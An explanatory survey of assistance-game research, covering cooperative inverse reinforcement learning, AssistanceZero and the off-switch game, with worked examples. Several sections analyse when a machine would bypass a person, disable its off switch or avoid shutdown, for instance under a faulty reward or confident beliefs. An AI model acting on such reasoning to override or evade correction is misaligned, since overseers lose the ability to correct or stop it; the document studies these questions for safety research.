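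The older method for this kind of learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome, and looks for behaviour that produces a high total. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it, usually assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using IRL to align a machine with a person. A machine that adopts the reward function it infers might try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for her. IRL also assumes that she acts as if the machine weren't there. For example, someone making coffee efficiently won't stop to show a robot where the spare supplies are.

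### The elements of the game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a common-payoff game between a person and a machine in which only the person knows the reward function. In one example, both players make paperclips and staples for the person, and the machine doesn't know which she prefers.

| Element | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the world can be in, which both players see | Her stock of each item, and the round |
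| Person's actions | What she can do | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Machine's actions | What it can do | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock and the round advances |
| Reward parameter, θ | What the person wants, which only she sees | The value of a paperclip, from 0 to 1; a staple is worth 1 − θ |
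| Shared reward | What both players receive, given the state, the actions and θ | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
| Prior | The probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know | Every θ is equally likely |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | 1, so both rounds count fully |

The parameter θ is the person's type. A better-informed machine earns more for both players, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, even though the game rewards neither directly. Uncertainty about θ can also give a machine a reason to let a person overrule it, as in the off-switch game.

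### Why the machine only needs to remember a belief

The best policy pair is the one with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the prior. Finding it is extremely hard for teams in general, because each player may have a long private history that the other has to reason about. In CIRL the only private information is θ, which the person sees at the start and which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replaced the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees the states and actions but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.4 and two paperclips otherwise". The person applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action. The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of a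 single decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters. For every policy pair in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

It follows that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each value of θ. The next state depends only on the current state and actions, so the past matters only for what it revealed about θ. The current belief, updated by Bayes' rule, contains all of that information.

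### Paperclips and staples

In the example, the person makes her two items first, and then the machine makes its batch alone. Because the reward is linear in θ, the machine can act as if θ were equal to m, its average under the current belief. Ninety paperclips are worth 90m, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m). Fifty of each is best when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

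If the person ignored the machine, she would get 2θ from two paperclips, 1 from one of each and 2(1 − θ) from two staples. She would make two paperclips if θ were above 1/2 and two staples if it were below. One of each would be as good only if θ were 1/2. A machine that expected this behaviour would infer from two staples that θ is between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, and would make 90 staples. It would respond to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each.

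Now suppose that she anticipates these replies. Adding the two rounds together, her choices are worth

Two staples, then 90 staples: 92(1 − θ)

One of each, then 50 of each: 51

Two paperclips, then 90 paperclips: 92θ

One of each beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92. It beats two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

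A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Making one of each in the first round gives her 1 instead of 1.02, a loss of 0.02. But the machine then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1.

With the new cut-offs, two staples imply an average θ of about 0.22, one of each implies 0.5 and two paperclips imply 0.78. The machine's best replies are still the same three batches, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that an efficient demonstration is not always the best response to a machine that expects efficient demonstrations. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to behave differently from what such a machine assumes.

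Teaching reduces her immediate payoff, so she doesn't always do it. At θ = 0.445 she would rather have 50 of each than 90 staples, but only by 0.05, and signalling this would lose her 0.11. The average gain from teaching in this example is also small, raising the expected total from 69 to 69.27, because only 11 per cent of possible preferences fall between the cut-offs.

### Demonstrations on a grid

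Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random position and steers itself. Rewards depend on how close the robot is to certain landmarks, and only the demonstrator knows how good or bad each landmark is.

An efficient demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator instead chooses the route with the highest value of

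reward along the route − η × (mismatch)²

where the mismatch is the difference between the landmarks this route passes and those the robot would expect a person with these preferences to pass on average, and η sets how much teaching counts. In the case they illustrate, the instructive route visits both high-reward areas.

They compared the two demonstrators on 500 random sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 landmark features. After instructive demonstrations, the robot estimated the preferences more accurately and lost less reward through not knowing them. A program generated both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment measures how much teaching would help a robot but not whether people teach.

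A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the demonstrator was. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. It learned nothing from the route if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different preferences led to the same best route, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which ones were correct.

### Teaching and interpreting at the same time

The robot on the grid still interpreted each route as if the demonstrator were not teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets both sides adapt. The person acts pedagogically, taking into account how each action will change the robot's belief. The robot interprets her actions pragmatically, the way a listener considers why a speaker chose those words and not others.

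The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses, so Fisac and colleagues solved for both together. They treated the person as noisily rational, so that she takes action a with probability proportional to exp(λQ(a)). Q(a) is the total reward the team can expect after a, including the benefit of a better-informed robot. The robot uses the same probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ after seeing her action. The solver works backwards from the end of the task to find action probabilities and belief updates that are consistent with each other at every step.

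In the cooking example, the person wants soup but the robot starts out expecting salad. At one point she waits. A person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup and finishes the recipe. A robot using ordinary IRL sees the same actions and fails. With four recipes and λ = 5, the team cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time with the pragmatic robot and 46 per cent with the IRL robot. With a much more erratic person (λ = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. The simulated people behind the first figure in each pair were designed to teach, so these results show how much teaching helps when people do it.

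### Computing the solution

The coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the person, so its problem grows quickly. If she has four possible actions and there are five recipes she might want, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 rules at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to avoid this search. Planning works backwards, so by the time the solver reaches a given step, it has already computed how the machine will reply to each action the person could take. Because the person knows θ, the solver can then calculate what she would do for each θ and discard every other rule without losing the optimal solution. The same method works for a noisily rational person, or for anyone whose action probabilities depend on the actions' expected values.

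With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one finished in under half a second. Malik and colleagues also adapted approximate solvers, which handled a cooking problem with about 10¹⁰ states. These advances make larger examples possible, but planning under partial observation is still hard in general.

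### Agreeing on one policy pair

The coordinator gives both players their policies before the game starts, but nobody can program the person to follow one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a coordination problem. Fisac and colleagues illustrate it with a blue button and a red button. Pressing blue could mean "pick up the blue object", or equally "pick up the red object" if both players expect that.

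The office-supplies game has the same problem. Suppose the person makes two paperclips when she wants staples, and the machine replies with 90 staples. This is also an equilibrium, and it averages 68.3, only about 1 less than the natural one. But if she follows the natural convention and the machine follows the reversed one, they average 24.8, less than the 51.5 they would average if the machine ignored her and always made 50 of each.

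Fisac and colleagues reply that people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, such as blue for blue. Another solution is for one player to commit to a strategy first. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses what is now the usual name for CIRL and similar models, and notes that in a common-payoff game the best equilibrium is also the best result for a leader who commits first. If the machine announced its replies in advance and kept to them, the person would only have to choose her best response.

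A machine that leads can also choose its commitments for what they will reveal about the person's goal, which is the idea behind interactive inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the office-supplies game repeats with the same θ, and the person responds to each announced policy without considering later rounds. If the machine announces that it will make 50 of each whatever she does, a person with θ = 0.49 makes two staples, which shows that θ is below 0.5. If it next announces the three replies from the equilibrium, she makes one of each, which shows that θ is above 0.446. A machine that had only watched her would have learned only that θ is below 0.5.

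Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied whether the two players can learn to coordinate without any agreement. In their repeated game, the person's goal θ can change every round, and the assistant sees her action but never θ. They designed a learning algorithm for each player. The person's algorithm works out a good policy pair from past rounds and changes it rarely, which gives the assistant's algorithm time to adapt. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed policy pair in hindsight would have earned.

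No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games can be much easier. The guarantee also requires both the person and the machine to follow an algorithm, which is a more practical difficulty.

### People who may not teach

Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how the person will act. In simulations with four recipes, teams succeeded over 90 per cent of the time on average if the simulated person taught. If she acted as though alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when she was rational and about 40 per cent when she was noisy. The robot's expectations mattered less. With a rational person who didn't teach, a robot expecting a rational teacher succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared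 with 70 per cent for one expecting a rational person acting alone.

They also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. The CIRL robot did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people do teach, but the evidence is weak because the researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching, and ten of the 12 had a technical background.

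A "literal" person pursues her goal directly, and a literal robot assumes that she does. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot expecting a teacher does worse with a literal person than a literal robot does with a teacher. The shared payoff explains this ordering. A literal robot is already the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with one that expects teaching cannot improve the result. Teaching is the person's best response to a literal robot, so the result cannot get worse if she starts to teach. On this argument, a designer who is unsure whether people will teach should build the literal robot.

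Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, dispute that advice with a block-building example. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

A literal robot assumes that someone who wants shape A always builds at the side, and that someone who wants shape B builds there half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this probability is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. A person who wants A then has no way to get it, because her only other option is to start on top, where A has no block.

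A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top to make her goal clear, so it takes a block at the side to mean A and builds A. A person who wants B loses nothing by signalling this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever every goal has its own signal, and the person loses nothing by using it, one round of best responses, starting from the literal person, reaches an optimal equilibrium. The office-supplies game doesn't meet this condition, because infinitely many values of θ share three actions and the person can lose something by signalling.

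They argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the robot's model of them is wrong. The block game supports this only in part. If b is 0.2, the literal robot averages 1.6 whether or not people teach, because everyone who wants B gets it and no one who wants A does. The pragmatic robot averages 2 if everyone teaches but 1.2 if no one does, because half of those who want B start at the side and end up with A. The pragmatic robot therefore does better only if more than half of people teach. However, someone who gets the wrong shape from it can start on top next time, whereas nothing a person does would get shape A from the literal robot.

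### AssistanceZero

Most of these examples have a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly, and both lose 1 for each mistake.

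PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, produced assistants that hardly helped. The best of many variants built only 7 per cent of the house. Most of an assistant's guesses are wrong early in training, so it learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose a good one, as in AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess. Paired with the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

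The assistant needs a realistic model of the person to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Real people building alone finished 80 per cent of the house in ten minutes. Models that only maximised reward finished at least 99 per cent, but predicted people's actions poorly. The best imitation model, trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people, predicted individual actions well but finished only 41 per cent. The researchers trained the final assistant with a hybrid model, which used imitation to guide a search and finished 75 per cent.

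AssistanceZero therefore computes a best response to a fixed model of the person, not an optimal policy pair. This avoids both the coordination problem and the question of whether people teach, because the assistant learns to use whatever signals the modelled person gives. However, the training model does not account for how people might change their behaviour as they get used to the assistant.

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between participants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building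 alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it would remove others in the same row.

The study did not include an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots in which people compare a model's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues thought the method would be hard to apply here, because a rater cannot easily judge a single move such as a step to the left. They also outlined how to train a chatbot with an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, the hidden parameter would be a description of the user's task, and a second language model would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. Because this reward would come only at the end of the conversation, the chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions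 first.

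## Working out when a machine should let a person overrule it

In an assistance game, the machine learns what a person wants from her actions, which can include reaching for the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine that treats this action as evidence about her goal would leave the switch working.

Many goals give a machine a reason to disable its off switch. A robot sent for coffee, for example, cannot bring it if someone turns the robot off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove that reason by adding to a fixed utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach could produce was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

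### The incentive to wait

The machine has one action in mind and moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the person. It can wait, which means telling her what it proposes and letting her decide. Or it can stop, by switching itself off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and stopping is worth 0. She knows U but cannot write it down for the machine, which has only a probability distribution over it. Both players receive the same payoff:

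| | Person switches it off | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine waits | 0 | U |
| Machine acts | U | U |
| Machine stops | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U, and let E stand for an average over the machine's beliefs. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], acting E[U] and stopping 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two:

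Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational person lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the machine off. Waiting therefore differs from acting only when U is negative, where it replaces a loss with 0, and from stopping only when U is positive, where it replaces 0 with a gain. So waiting is never worse than either, and Δ is never negative. If the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is greater than 0 and waiting is the only best choice.

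*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The booking's value to her is U, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she refuses in the 40 per cent of cases where U is negative. U averages −20 in those cases, so asking avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 and is worth 18. If U instead ranges from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking is still slightly better, even though the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel.

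This holds only if her answer is connected to U. Suppose she approved the first booking 60 per cent of the time, as before, but at random. Asking would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking outright. In general, if the action goes ahead with a fixed probability k whatever its value, waiting is worth kE[U]. This lies between the value of acting and the value of stopping, so it never exceeds the better of the two. A machine that models the person's decision as random therefore gains nothing by leaving its switch alone.

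A machine that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her either. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, waiting for her decision cannot improve the expected outcome, and makes it worse if she might switch the machine off by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for such a machine only if the person is perfectly rational. Their argument for building machines that are uncertain about their objectives rests on this contrast between certain and uncertain machines.

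### Comparing the machine's judgement with the person's

People are not perfectly rational, so the next step is to let the person make mistakes. Say that the action is worth +10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, with q at least 1/2, and that she judges it correctly with probability p. Acting is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1)

If the machine waits, a good action goes ahead with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so waiting is worth

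10qp − 10(1 − q)(1 − p) = 10(p + q − 1)

The second minus the first is 10(p − q), so waiting beats acting exactly when p exceeds q. In that case, p + q is greater than 1, so waiting also beats stopping.

| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | 2 | 9 |
| Machine waits, p = 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Machine waits, p = 1 | 6 | 9.5 |

A machine that is 60 per cent sure its action is good should wait for a person who judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, but a machine that is 95 per cent sure should act without waiting. In the second case, the person would block nine-tenths of the bad actions, or 4.5 per cent of all cases, but also a tenth of the good ones, or 9.5 per cent of all cases. The machine should wait regardless of its confidence only if the person's judgement is perfect.

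### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

A fixed p treats trivial and grave decisions alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a noisily rational person, who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means more errors. At β = 5, she judges an action worth ±10 correctly 88 per cent of the time, so a machine that is 95 per cent sure should act without her. If the action is worth ±20, she is right 98 per cent of the time and the same machine should wait. If it is worth only ±1, she is right 55 per cent of the time, and even a machine that is 60 per cent sure should go ahead. On this model a machine should consult people about the decisions that matter most, provided that people really do take more care over them.

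For a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive has a compact form. A standard identity for normal variables gives E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with U. Subtracting the value of the machine's best guess, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 if not, leaves

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(she overrules the machine's best guess)

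The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her decision follows U. The second is the loss her interference would cause if it were unrelated to U. If she responds at random, π′ is zero and only the second term remains, as with lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

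Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether machines should be made as uncertain as possible, as the formula might seem to recommend, and found that value was highest when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence. In the version they tested, a designer builds the machine for an unknown customer, and the machine gets a noisy indication of what that customer wants. Making the machine treat the indication as less reliable than it was strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

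### Five numbers that settle the choice

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normally distributed beliefs and this pattern of human error are often unrealistic. They also wanted every player to be rational, so they treated a fallible person as a random draw between two rational ones, one who wants the best outcome for that person and one who wants the worst. With only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one, so this treatment loses nothing.

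The machine's choice depends on five numbers: the probability q that the action is good, its average benefit G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, the probability r₁ that the person allows a good action, and the probability r₂ that she blocks a bad one.

Acting: qG − (1 − q)L

Waiting: qr₁G − (1 − q)(1 − r₂)L

Their theorem as printed has r₂ in the last term where 1 − r₂ belongs, which would make waiting more harmful the better she is at blocking bad actions. The proof has the right term. From it, waiting beats acting when

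(1 − q)r₂L > q(1 − r₁)G

The left side is the harm she would prevent, and the right side is the benefit she would wrongly block. With G = L = 10 and r₁ = r₂ = p, the condition reduces to p > q, but comparing accuracy is enough only when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, acting is now worth 4.5 and waiting 8.05, so the machine should wait for her even though she is wrong more often than it is.

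In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find it counterintuitive that a person would minimise her own utility, and object that Wängberg and colleagues' machine never learns what she prefers. The first objection affects only the interpretation, since the arithmetic is the same whatever the source of error. The second identifies a real gap, because the five numbers leave out where the machine's beliefs come from.

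Benavoli and colleagues study a version of the game in which a noisily rational person first sends the machine a set of choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers when only the amount of butter differs. The machine uses these choices to estimate her utility, with some uncertainty, and then decides whether to make a new recipe, leave things as they are or defer to her. They show that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility, and that she has no incentive to lie about her choices.

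### When each side knows something the other does not

So far we have assumed that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, because the machines that would be hardest to switch off may also know a great deal that people do not.

Their main example is a person who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code gives both of them these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

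| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, she still agrees only on version 2.0. The four cases then give 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75. This is the best the two can do, and it requires the assistant to bypass a perfectly rational person half the time.

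Mistakes with legacy code do little harm, and the assistant can see when code is legacy, but a person with version 1.0 would refuse it for fear that it was modern. Anyone who knows the assistant's policy can also infer that the code is modern when the assistant waits and asks.

At the extremes, the results are what one would expect. If the person observes everything that the assistant does, some optimal policy pair has it always wait. If the assistant observes everything that she does, it never needs to. Between the extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

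| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, which makes her a good judge of type B code. Always waiting would then average 7/6, but the assistant does better by running type A at once and asking her only about type B, which averages 4/3.

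Communication has similarly mixed effects on whether the assistant should wait. In the original example, if the assistant could tell her the code type, it could always wait, and she would choose correctly in all four cases, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can report everything it observes, some optimal policy has it always wait. If the person can report everything she observes, the assistant never needs to wait. More communication never reduces the best achievable payoff.

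Even limited communication can make the assistant wait for the person less often. In some games, a single extra message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting, because it lets the two divide the decisions better. Restricting what the person can say can also make the assistant wait less.

Although these policies maximise the person's payoff in the model, Garber and colleagues argue that she may still have reason to object, because that payoff may leave out part of what she cares about, such as keeping control. They do not know how often games like these arise in practice.

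### A machine that has learned enough

The machine's incentive to wait comes from its uncertainty, so the incentive shrinks as the machine learns. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine's belief is normal with mean 10 and the person is perfectly rational, the incentive is 3.96 with a standard deviation of 20, but only 0.04 with a standard deviation of 5. It never becomes negative with a perfectly rational person, but a small drawback to asking, such as a delay, would outweigh it. With a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, the incentive is negative once q passes 0.9.

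Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were others, the machine might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. Suppose q is 0.6 and p is 0.9, so waiting is worth 5. An investigation that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time would be worth 10(0.95 + 0.6 − 1) = 5.5, so bypassing her would still be the machine's best choice, even though it starts out quite unsure of what she wants.

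Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make asking worse than acting. In the hotel example with U between −10 and 90, suppose the user's answer misrepresents her wishes with probability ε, because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving it or herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, compared with 40 for booking outright, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. For any positive ε, a sufficiently confident assistant would also book without asking.

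This seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which says that free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument exactly analogous to Good's. Neth answers that by waiting, the machine gains information but also gives up the power to ignore it. If it kept that power, it would always be willing to listen, but it might not obey. In the ±10 example with q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, an objection from the person lowers the probability that the action is good only to 0.68, so a machine that could ignore her would still go ahead.

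Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected payoff and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that machines will meet either condition. A designer may want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could at best approximate it. A machine that allows for its own updating errors can have reason to refuse free information.

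One reply is that a machine in this position is right not to wait. If it really is correct 95 per cent of the time and the person 90 per cent, she loses by having the last word, as the toddler would. Neth accepts this reasoning when the machine's starting beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without anyone having to specify their preferences correctly in advance. If the machine waits only when its starting beliefs are sensible, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

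### A wrong prior or a wrong reward function

A machine with a bad prior can fail in exactly the cases where the switch is needed. Suppose it estimates the probability q that an action is good at 0.95, when only 60 per cent of such actions are good. It acts on an expected payoff of 9, but the average payoff is 2. Waiting for a person who judges correctly with probability p = 0.9 would have been worth 5. She cannot correct the mistake by refusing, because the machine acts without waiting for her decision.

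In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built examples where the error is in the reward function. The person has one of two equally likely goals, and the machine does not know which. A safe plan is worth 1 under either goal, while a risky plan is worth 2 under the first and −50 under the second. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine values the risky plan at 2 or 54.

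The faulty machine is uncertain about the goal, as the theory recommends, but it prefers the risky plan under both goals, so nothing the person tells it changes what it does. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and she has the second goal, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The payoff in every other case is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to follow it.

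Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown instruction helps. The person orders the safe plan, then orders a shutdown if the machine goes ahead with the risky one. A sound machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which the person can't give the shutdown instruction, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

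Carey tried two fixes to make faulty machines shut down. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes sound machines shut down too, so nobody benefits from them. The second compensates the machine for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the shutdown button leaves the machine worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, such as spare parts.

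Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and their theorem holds if the prior and the reward function are right. Carey answers that an off switch is for occasions when something else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it and some incentive to keep it.

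### Ranking deference above the task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) moves in Carey's direction by separating shutdown from the machine's estimate of what the person wants. It treats the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which the person's message includes a shutdown command as well as her preferences about the task. One requirement is that the machine's preferences about the task and about shutdown do not depend on each other. The non-Archimedean utilities in the title rank one thing so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for losing any of the first.

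In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gets a similar ranking from ordinary numbers. His machine has five separate utilities, which reward, in order of priority, waiting for the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or stopping.

In the ±10 example, if we ignore the middle three and give the task a weight of 1, any weight above 10 on waiting is enough to make the machine wait. It would then lose more than 20 by acting, and the task payoff can never differ by more than 20. The machine waits whatever p and q are, so neither further learning nor a wrong prior about the task can change its choice. Nayebi proves that this also holds in the partially observable game, however information is divided between the two players.

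A machine that defers gives up whatever it could have gained by acting alone. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, that loss is 0.5 per decision. In the file-deletion example, a deferring machine that sends no messages would average 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi's machine can send truthful messages, however, and could reach 2 by naming the code type. It would also wait for the toddler, so someone else has to decide who gets the switch.

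A machine that always waits for the person's decision can still do harm on average. If q is 0.5 and the person is right only 30 per cent of the time, for example, its average payoff is −2. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. To guarantee no expected harm, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the machine off whenever she has reason to expect the action to be worse than stopping, and that stopping is harmless on average.

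The ranking also has to be correct in the machine that engineers build. For cases where training only approximates the five utilities, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by a multiple of the approximation error. This bound is reassuring when the error is small, but a sign error like Carey's in the utility for waiting would push it above 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

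## Modelling a person and a machine that adapt to each other moment by moment

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes one action and the person makes one decision. When a driver shares the steering with her car, both act continuously instead of taking turns. She feels the wheel move and pushes back or gives way, while the car measures her push and adjusts its own many times a second. A person and a powered exoskeleton also adjust to each other continuously as the person walks, as do two cars merging into one lane.

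### Differential games

A differential game can model a person and a machine that continuously adapt to each other. It specifies a state that changes continuously, an equation for how both players' actions change it, and a cost that each player accumulates over time. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, so a lower cost is better for the player. In robotics, the cost is usually a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort.

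Suppose a person and a robot hold the same handle and both want it at a target. Let x be its distance from the target, and let its velocity be the sum of their pushes:

dx/dt = u_h + u_r

Each player's running cost is 3x² plus the square of their own push. Say that she pushes back at p_h times the distance and the robot at p_r times. The distance then shrinks at the rate p_h + p_r. If it starts at 1, her total cost is

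(3 + p_h²) / (2(p_h + p_r))

which is lowest when p_h² + 2p_h p_r = 3. The robot's condition is the same with the two players swapped, so in the Nash equilibrium p_h = p_r = 1 and each has a cost of 1. If she were alone, she would push back at 1.73 times the distance, for a cost of 1.73. Together they each work less, and the handle still arrives sooner.

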